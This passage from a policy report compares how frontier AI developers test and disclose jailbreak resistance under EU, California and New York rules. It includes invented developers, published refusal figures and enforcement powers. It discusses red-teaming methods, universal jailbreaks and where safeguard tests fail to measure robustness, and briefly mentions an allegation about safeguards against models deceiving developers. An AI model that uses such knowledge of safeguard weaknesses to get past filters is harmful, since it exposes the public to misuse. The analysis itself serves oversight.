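Some of the expertise DIGIT needs could come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched the same month at Binghamton University. More than 80 researchers there will test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. They will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a New York research consortium. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will study whether AI systems can produce dangerous results and how open the systems are to manipulation. These questions are close to what a jailbreak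 test measures. The state also expects the centre to review the frameworks that developers publish and recommend stronger requirements.

The RAISE Act does not mention the centre, so it gives the researchers no right to see redacted passages or unpublished test results. They could still run the same jailbreak test on every major publicly available model, which no developer has to do. That would produce comparable figures without a new rule, although the researchers could usually test only the complete system, not the model with its filters off.

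Enforcement falls mainly to the attorney general, Letitia James, who can sue large developers for the act's main penalties. On 17 November 2026 James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to lead this work, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will also propose policies and give technical support to other investigations. A team that can read a system card critically is more likely than a general consumer protection team to notice a misleading claim about a filter. But ASSET will also help enforce laws on chatbots and on intimate images, so frontier developers will get only part of its attention.

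At the end of October 2026, Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, a bill that would go further than the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, and that state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. The attorney general could also ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, which would restore some of the force of the June 2025 bill.

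Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners would need as much technical knowledge as the companies' own researchers. Snyder cited the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which outside researchers had only limited information and a few days to review it. Examiners with better access could check whether a company had tested its filters as thoroughly as it claimed. Their findings could be compared across companies only if the state also gave them a common test to apply.

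## The same safeguard reported under the three sets of rules

Suppose developers A and B each release a new flagship model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, and each relies on a filter to block requests for such help. The companies and all their figures are invented. Both are large frontier developers under the state laws, and both have signed the EU code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it in reality, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR.

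Developer A runs 5,000 scripted attacks, and the model gives harmful help in 20 of them. The attack success rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.6%.

Developer B hires experts who spend 600 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none, but one may still exist. If such experts find jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 600 hours is e^(−600*r*). This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/600, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one jailbreak per 200 hours.

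### Why the two results cannot be ranked

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A and B don't meet the first condition, because A counts attacks and B counts hours.

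Converting B's hours into attacks requires the number of attempts per hour, which B hasn't reported. If B's experts made ten attempts an hour, they failed 6,000 times in a row, and the upper bound on their success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%, far below A's rate. If they made one careful attempt an hour, the bound is 0.5%, which is within A's interval. The conversion is also doubtful in principle, because experts learn from each refusal and their later attempts are better than their first.

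The two companies also count different events. A records a success whenever one attack gets an answer to one request, whereas B records only universal jailbreaks. Suppose A built its set by applying each of 250 attack templates to the same 20 requests. Its 20 successes could come from 20 templates that each worked once, or from a single template that worked on every request, which is the kind of jailbreak B's experts were looking for. The rate is 0.4% in both cases, but in the second the interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if attacks succeed or fail independently. B's experts may have got answers to dozens of single questions without finding a universal jailbreak.

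A's figure also depends on how many tries each attack had, unless the same 20 attacks always work and the rest never do. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that didn't account for the number of tries. One jailbreak method had a reported success rate of 89% and a rival had 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. In their own experiment on Llama 2, an older Meta model, 83% of harmful requests succeeded without a jailbreak when each had 50 tries and the model was set to give widely varying answers.

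The skill of the attacker matters at least as much. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer built. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8%) and 231 of the expert ones (46%) were. Grok did worse in both tests, but if its developer had published only the random result and Google only the expert one, Gemini would have looked about seven times as vulnerable as Grok.

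This finding also gives some support to a common metric, because either test would have ranked the two models in the same order if both developers had used it. But neither test found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither could show which of those two was stronger.

Scoring errors are a particular problem for A because its success rate is so low. With 5,000 answers to check, A would probably use another AI model as a judge. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, a true rate *a* becomes an expected reported rate of *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). The automated scoring that Timm and colleagues used wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks. At that rate, 5,000 attacks on a perfect filter would produce about 115 false successes, nearly six times the 20 that A reported. The same scoring missed 33% of the real successes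 in biology. If A's judge missed the same share and raised no false alarms, about 30 attacks really succeeded.

Using the same judge for both companies wouldn't necessarily solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

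Finally, A may have tested only the filter, while B tested the whole system, including refusal training. In that case, A's figure would understate how well its customers are protected.

### What A and B would have to add

The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. A and B would then need to add four things to their results:

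- **Attacker skill.** Each developer states who wrote the attacks, what they knew about the filter, and what time and tools they had. Sixty people working separately for ten hours each would probably miss a jailbreak that takes one person 50 hours to develop, but B could describe their work as 600 hours too.
- **Attack set.** Each developer states how many templates and requests it used, and how many tries it allowed. The choice of requests matters because, as Timm and colleagues point out, safeguards may find the most extreme ones easier to recognise.
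- **Scoring rule.** Each developer defines a harmful answer, states how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, and gives the judge's error rates on its own system.
- **Safeguards switched on.** Each developer states whether it attacked the filter, the model or the complete system, and which customers use that version.

These additions would let readers understand each result, but to compare the filters, readers would need both companies to run the same test. B could run A's scripts, for example, or A could hire B's experts for 600 hours. Even then, a small difference could be due to chance. If B had 10 successes in 5,000 attacks, half as many as A, its 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 0.4% and overlap with A's.

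### What the AI Office would receive

Even the minimum A could send the AI Office would be fairly informative. Under the rules that Samwald and colleagues wrote for the Model Report, A would have to report the 20 successes, explain how it wrote the scripts and describe its judge. It would also have to supply five random samples, which would probably all be failed attacks. A would have to add any success that materially affected its understanding of the risk, though it could try to argue that a garbled or incomplete answer didn't.

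B would have to report the 600 hours and the access and resources its experts had. It would also have to disclose any answers they got to single questions, since these matter to the risk even if no jailbreak was universal. Both companies would have to compare the risk with and without safeguards, but they could do so in words.

A's minimum is legally less secure than the other, because the EU code requires state-of-the-art testing of safeguards that a release decision depends on. The AI Office could reasonably doubt that scripted attacks alone are enough.

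In a full disclosure, A would send all 5,000 exchanges with their scores, the judge's error rates, and the results of the same attacks with the filter off. B would send its experts' qualifications and complete session logs. The AI Office would then know how each company had tested its filter, but it couldn't rank the filters without running its own test or asking the companies to run one.

### What the public would receive under the EU code

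Neither A nor B would have to publish anything if it judged that a summary wasn't necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. If they did publish summaries, the same general sentence about a tested filter might be enough for both, and a reader couldn't tell that one company had used scripts and the other had hired experts.

A full public disclosure would give the figures, their intervals and the four additions, but leave out the wording of successful attacks and any details that would help someone reconstruct them.

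### What California would require

Under SB 53, the minimum disclosure depends on whether each company's framework includes the filter test in its risk assessment. If it does, Company A could write that the filter blocked nearly all attacks, and Company B that experts found no universal jailbreak. If it doesn't, each company could arguably report only that it had carried out the testing it promised in its framework.

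The ban on misleading statements in Public.Law's text of SB 53 would limit how far the companies could shorten their results. B would take a legal risk by writing "no jailbreak" if its experts had got answers to individual questions. A would take one by advertising that its filter stops 99.6% of attacks if it knew that a single template had worked on every request. Either company would struggle to plead good faith if its own test records contradicted its statement.

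Staff could expose such a statement. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on risk, but Kodama and Chen point out that an older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government. An engineer who had only run A's scripts would therefore be protected if they reported a misleading claim about those scripts.

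For a full disclosure, the company would publish the same figures and test conditions in its system card as in the full public version under the EU code. It could again leave out working attacks.

### What New York would require

From January 2027, A and B would have to provide the same summaries in New York as in California, so the shortest acceptable transparency report would be the same in both states. But New York State Senate bill S8828 requires a more detailed framework. In it, A would probably have to explain that it relies on scripted attacks, and B how it chooses its experts and how long they work. Readers could learn a good deal from this about attacker skill and the attack set, even if the transparency report had only one sentence on the result.

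A full disclosure would be the same as in California, and one system card could serve both states.

Unlike the two state laws, the EU code sets no penalty of its own for false statements. Enforcement depends on the AI Act, which lets the Commission request information, model access and model recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The table shows the minimum that either developer would owe.

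| | EU code: AI Office | EU code: public | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Every safeguard, how it meets the robustness rule, and its limitations | High-level description, if publication is necessary | The developer's approach to mitigations, in its framework | How the developer handles mitigations, "in detail", in its framework |
| Testing duty | Tests under attack, more thorough the more the release decision relies on the safeguard | No separate duty | Only what the developer's framework promises | Only what the developer's framework promises |
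| Test result | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and at least five random samples per evaluation | High-level description of risk assessment results, if publication is necessary | Summary, if the test is part of the risk assessment | Summary, if the test is part of the risk assessment |
| Comparison with and without safeguards | Required, but can be in words | Not required | Not required | Not required |
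| Prescribed metric | None | None | None | None, though a state office may add reporting requirements |
| Recipient | AI Office | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards | What is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Same as SB 53 |
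| Penalty for false statements | None in the code; enforcement is under the AI Act | None in the code; enforcement is under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

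## 2026: what developers have disclosed about their safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public more about their newest models than developers A and B would have to disclose. Each company published a detailed system card in November 2026, and each has reported this year that a new model handled some harmful requests worse than earlier ones did. But the two companies measure their safeguards differently, and the figures that allow a fair comparison between them come from outside testers.

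### Who has signed the EU code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta declined to sign the code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed it, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of the four was on the September list. The AI Act still applies to them, but they have not promised to follow the code's rules on outside evaluators or published summaries.

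Fewer companies will send the AI Office a Model Report than have signed. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that companies can sign the safety chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk and no plans to build one. Several of the smaller signatories are presumably in this position.

The Commission's page for the code names the signatories but does not link to any summaries they have published, so readers have to look on each company's own site. Failing to find a summary there does not mean the company has broken the code, because the code does not always require one.

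### The published frameworks

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all have public frameworks of the kind SB 53 requires. Three of them had published one well before California passed the law.

Google released version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. It sets "Critical Capability Levels", abilities that could make a model a severe risk unless Google adds mitigations. Earlier versions date from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google announced the earlier versions in press releases, but not this one. SB 53 doesn't require a press release, but it requires developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks.

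xAI calls its document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is almost exactly the statute's own term. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it mentions in its September system card, in addition to the older Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to class models as "High" or "Critical" in several areas of risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own risk thresholds, so their classifications don't show which company's model would be more useful to someone building a weapon. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model with looser safeguards, had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for biology.

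Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complained that readers need to know what score would have triggered the threshold. This criticism is fair, because a test result is much less informative if nobody outside the company knows which result would have changed its decision.

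### Biological safeguards: what OpenAI and its testers published

Biology is the best domain for a comparison because SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters on and off. These are the refusal rates on its benchmark of requests for help with evading the screening of DNA orders:

| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Filters off, early variant | 2.1% |
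| Filters off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

SecureBio argued that the model's own refusals matter even when the filters work, because attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. SecureBio's figures cover only one kind of request, but they are close to the comparison with and without safeguards that the EU code requires in a Model Report.

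SecureBio also published its timetable. It got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated variants on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That gave it 15 working days, including about a week with the updated variants. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests, though OpenAI's own testing may have taken longer. SecureBio had enough time to find a serious weakness, and OpenAI had enough time to fix it. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

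The public learned of the weakness on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. By then OpenAI had disclosed a broadly similar problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the system card's highlights that OpenAI adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusals of high-risk requests after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting this plainly and described the problem as partly mitigated.

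OpenAI explained at least one of its omissions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas, but it published the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this task. A developer could likewise report who ran a jailbreak test, which version they used, what they concluded and why details are missing, without helping attackers.

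### Biological safeguards: Anthropic, xAI and Google

As before, Anthropic sells its newest model in two versions: Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply to use it for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The system card for these models includes a detailed test of how much Mythos can help with difficult scientific work. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions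 produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These are results about capability. They help explain why Fable needs safeguards, but they don't show how hard those safeguards are to break.

Anthropic has published less precise results on the safeguards themselves. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked for one, and less severe jailbreaks may still exist. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's behaviour on Anthropic's own website.

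When Fable 5's filters detect a risky biology question, the system falls back to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that an update had reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fewer false refusals would help doctors and students, but the reduction is hard to interpret without the original fallback rate. It could mean a drop from 20% of biology questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. Readers would also need the attack success rate before and after the update to know whether the filters had become easier to get past.

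Fable 5's system card, published in June, was out of date by August, when Anthropic changed the biology filters it described. Anthropic announced the change, but SB 53 arguably doesn't require a new report when only the filters change, so another developer might not have disclosed it.

xAI covers biology as part of a wider category. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, the company describes its methods and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It assesses malicious use separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the same three subjects, and adds machine-learning research and an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its evaluations and its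 mitigation plans in such reports, and summarises them in shorter model cards. The Gemini 3 Pro report dates from November 2025, before SB 53 applied, so it can't show what that law's reporting duty has changed.

### Which numbers can be compared

The companies' cybersecurity figures are all percentages, but they measure different things. In a post before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter on Fable 5 blocked a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases".

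These figures don't show that Fable 5 is better protected. OpenAI's figure covers a set of jailbreak tests and comes from a passage about the model's own refusals, which are only one layer of its safeguards. The figure for Fable 5 covers a single technique that Anthropic already knew about and had good reason to block, and a filter that stops that technique every time could still miss a new one.

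If OpenAI used the same tests for both models, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests and knew about them while training the model.

Here are the main published figures on safeguards in both domains:

| Result | What it counts | Safeguards tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% refused, then 100% after an update | Requests on a DNA-screening benchmark | GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals | SecureBio |
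| 100% refused | Requests on the same benchmark | GPT-6.2 Astra with full production safeguards | SecureBio |
| About 85% fewer fallbacks | Biology requests passed to a weaker model | Fable 5's biology filters | Anthropic |
| 91.5% refused, up from 59% | Requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | GPT-6 Astra's own refusals | OpenAI |
| Over 99% blocked | Uses of one known jailbreak technique | A new filter on Fable 5 | Poireault |

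Readers can compare SecureBio's results with one another and GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, but none of OpenAI's figures in the table has a counterpart from Anthropic.

Anthropic has also compared results with and without safeguards in cybersecurity, but the tests didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards. In its June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its filters detected the cybersecurity work and passed it to that older model. To assess how the safeguards hold up against attackers, Anthropic relied on red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders, and concluded that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

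Outside testers have come closest to a common metric. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on several companies' models. SecureBio has results on its DNA-screening benchmark for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can compare refusals across two companies.

Shared tests of capability are already routine. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 and far above the human experts' 21.6%. SecureBio excludes refused answers from these scores, so they measure what a model knows rather than what its customers can get from it. A shared test of safeguards is harder to maintain because developers can train against it, but SecureBio's work suggests that one is feasible, at least for narrow kinds of request.

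### How disclosures have changed since 2025

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 can be compared fairly directly, because both models were updates to an existing series. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December, describes the mitigation approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so readers had to consult those earlier cards for the full account.

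OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on safeguards and threat modelling, on internal deployment, and on each area of dangerous capability. Mowshowitz lists further parts on jailbreak robustness, security controls and safeguards against distillation. The card also includes a change log, which should help outsiders see what OpenAI has revised since publication.

The later card therefore covers safeguards in more detail. One plausible reason is that SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The card's section on internal deployment is also consistent with the law, which addresses companies' use of their own models. But OpenAI had more risk to explain, whatever the law required, because it classed both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

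Later documents don't always allow better comparisons. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it had rerun jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked. Less than three months later, it reported the regressions in GPT-6.2. OpenAI keeps changing its tests, but tracking its progress requires tests that stay the same.

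xAI's documents changed more in structure. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August 2025, the company grouped its tests by the model's behaviour: abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The April 2026 card has separate headings for loss of control, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These are the four risks that the EU code requires signatories to examine, and xAI has signed the chapter that lists them. The match may be partly a coincidence, because other companies' frameworks already used similar categories. In the card itself, xAI ties its dual-use tests to its own framework.

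Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, Fortune (2025) reported. When Google later published one, an AI governance expert called it "meager", and Google promised a more complete report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Critics made similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

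SB 53 now limits these choices. Google could no longer wait several weeks if its model was above the law's computing threshold, and OpenAI could not exempt a model just by giving it a different label. But a very capable model can fall below the threshold, so a system card published in 2026 isn't proof that the law required one.

Detailed testing for biological risks predates all three sets of rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found that Anthropic had already reported more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, some of them with outside experts. These evaluations took up 16 pages of the model's system card. OpenAI's chapter on biological capabilities for GPT-6.2 is also 16 pages long, by Turner's page numbers. Length is a crude measure, but it suggests that the rules did not create this kind of reporting.

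The evidence so far suggests that the rules have made disclosure more regular and the topics covered more alike. There is much weaker evidence that they have changed how companies measure safeguards. SecureBio is an independent organisation that publishes its own work, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to have SecureBio's test done or to publish the 2.1% figure.

### Independent reviews

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code provides for a regular public review of what companies disclose, so outsiders have had to do it.

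The Future of Life Institute's review is the most systematic, although it was done before any of the three sets of rules applied. It compared what seven companies had published about their tests for dangerous capabilities, recording the level of detail, whether the results were quantitative, whether they had a human or AI baseline, and how each company classified the model under its own framework. On biology and chemistry, it rated Anthropic's reporting as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, and found that DeepSeek had published nothing. The criteria are sensible, and a reviewer could apply most of them to jailbreak tests. But this comparison covered capability tests, so a company could have scored well without disclosing how its filters performed.

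Newsletter authors have reviewed the 2026 cards within days of their release. They read each card and comment on what is new, so their reviews are less consistent than an index but quicker and often more pointed. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, but doubted that the company's precautions would be enough when it mattered most. In the Anthropic review, Mowshowitz objected to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds.

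These reviewers can point out weak reasoning, but they depend on the developer for the underlying data. SecureBio, by contrast, produced its own data. It also reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and published the methods and limitations in a technical report. None of this work was an audit of whether OpenAI complied with SB 53 or the EU code.

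### Alleged departures from published commitments

In 2025, critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Those promises were voluntary, so the main consequence for Google was bad publicity.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Such a violation could carry a legal penalty. OpenAI had classed the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developers. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long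 periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The dispute was about the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by customers, but companies and critics could argue about a jailbreak test in the same way. If a framework promises "rigorous external testing" of a biology filter, they may disagree about whether a week of testing is rigorous. After such a dispute, a company can clarify its wording by making a stronger or weaker commitment.

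In 2026, a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls, Poireault reported when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in July with new safeguards. This was the government's strongest known response to a jailbreak that year, and it did not come through any of the three sets of rules.

### What outsiders cannot see

The full Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office are the most detailed documents, but they are confidential. Outsiders can't check whether a signatory reported a jailbreak that it left out of its system card, or whether the AI Office asked for more than the five sample exchanges per test. A short public system card is therefore weak evidence that the company told the regulator little. The regulator could equally have received a long report with poor tests in it.

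California receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and New York will receive them from January 2027. These summaries, which might show how a company's own staff use versions with fewer safeguards, are also confidential.

Anthropic's August risk report is a partial exception to this secrecy. The published version is redacted, but it includes a section on the scope of the redactions and notes on the report's coverage of unreleased models. Readers can see that the company removed material and what rules it followed. They still have to trust its judgement about whether the missing passages would change their view of its safeguards.

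## 2026 and 2027: who could impose a common reporting format

The AI Office is in the best position to impose a common reporting format, because it already receives the most detailed safeguard results and can now demand more. New York's new office will be able to add reporting requirements once the RAISE Act takes effect. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Researchers and industry groups also write reporting standards, but they can't enforce them.

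### The AI Office's enforcement powers

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documentation (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In serious cases, the AI Office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach 3% of global revenue, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

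The AI Office could use Article 91 to create a common format without any change to the EU code. The article lets the Commission request documents the developer has already written and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office could send every company the same questions about its jailbreak tests: who the attackers were, how long they worked, which safeguards were on and what counted as a success. The invented developers A and B would still report 5,000 scripted attacks and 600 hours of expert work, but the AI Office would know the conditions of both tests.

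The AI Office could use Article 92 to produce comparable results by running the same attacks on both companies' models, or by appointing experts to run them. It may do so to judge compliance if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act does not require it to publish the results.

By December 2026 the AI Office had made only modest use of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which covers adversarial testing. Those questions may have covered safeguard tests, but the answers go to the AI Office, not the public. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use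 its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. Informal talks can lead to quick fixes for a weak test, but they are unlikely to produce a reporting format that outsiders can use.

Running a shared jailbreak test also takes skilled staff. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate advises it on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

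### Guidance, the review of the code and technical standards

The AI Office can also issue guidance on the EU code. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and turns the main rule into a detailed checklist. The office could use a similar checklist for the safeguard section of the Model Report to ask companies for attacker skill, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and which safeguards were switched on. The code would not need to change, because it already requires companies to explain how they ran and scored each test.

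The AI Office has started to standardise one of these items, the skill of the testers. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the proposal received positive feedback and some concerns, and that the AI Office may still change its views. Such scores would help the office judge how much weight to give a report that experts found no jailbreak, but they would not make the experts use the same test.

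The companies that signed the EU code also meet in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The taskforce aims to make companies apply the code consistently, and it could agree on a template for reporting safeguard results. At its July 2026 meeting, the safety discussion was about monitoring models after release and clauses that let a company relax its limits if a competitor releases something unsafe, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

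*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found biological risk evaluations hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Its priorities include having developers report how well their safeguards perform and resist attack, and creating a standardised format for reporting biological uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone do harmful biological work. GovAI notes that some of the paper's nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

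A revision could come fairly soon, because the first of the AI Office's two-yearly reviews is due by about July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The European Commission may also propose a faster process for updates. But signatories don't have to accept a new version, and a company that expected to score badly on a prescribed test could refuse to sign. Article 56 of the Act lets the Commission adopt binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but it has found this one adequate and would probably have to reverse that judgement first.

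A harmonised European standard would give companies a better reason to adopt a shared test. Under Article 55, a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is more legal protection than the code offers. The European standards bodies began their work under the Act with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and progress has been slow. According to Lawfare, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules on those systems to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards are ready. The proposal does not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, but it suggests that a harmonised jailbreak test could take years.

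International standards are available sooner but are less specific. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company could follow it and still choose its own jailbreak test. Following it also does not by itself create the presumption of conformity in Article 55.

### Illinois: audits of a company's own promises

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The frontier AI framework it requires covers the same ten subjects as California's, and a company must describe how it "approaches" each one, the same weaker verb that California uses. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

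The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that contains these duties. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so if a company promised 100 hours of outside red-teaming, the auditor would check whether it carried them out. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor arguably has to compare public claims about a filter with the company's test records, which no official in California routinely does.

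The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors fairly good conditions for this work:

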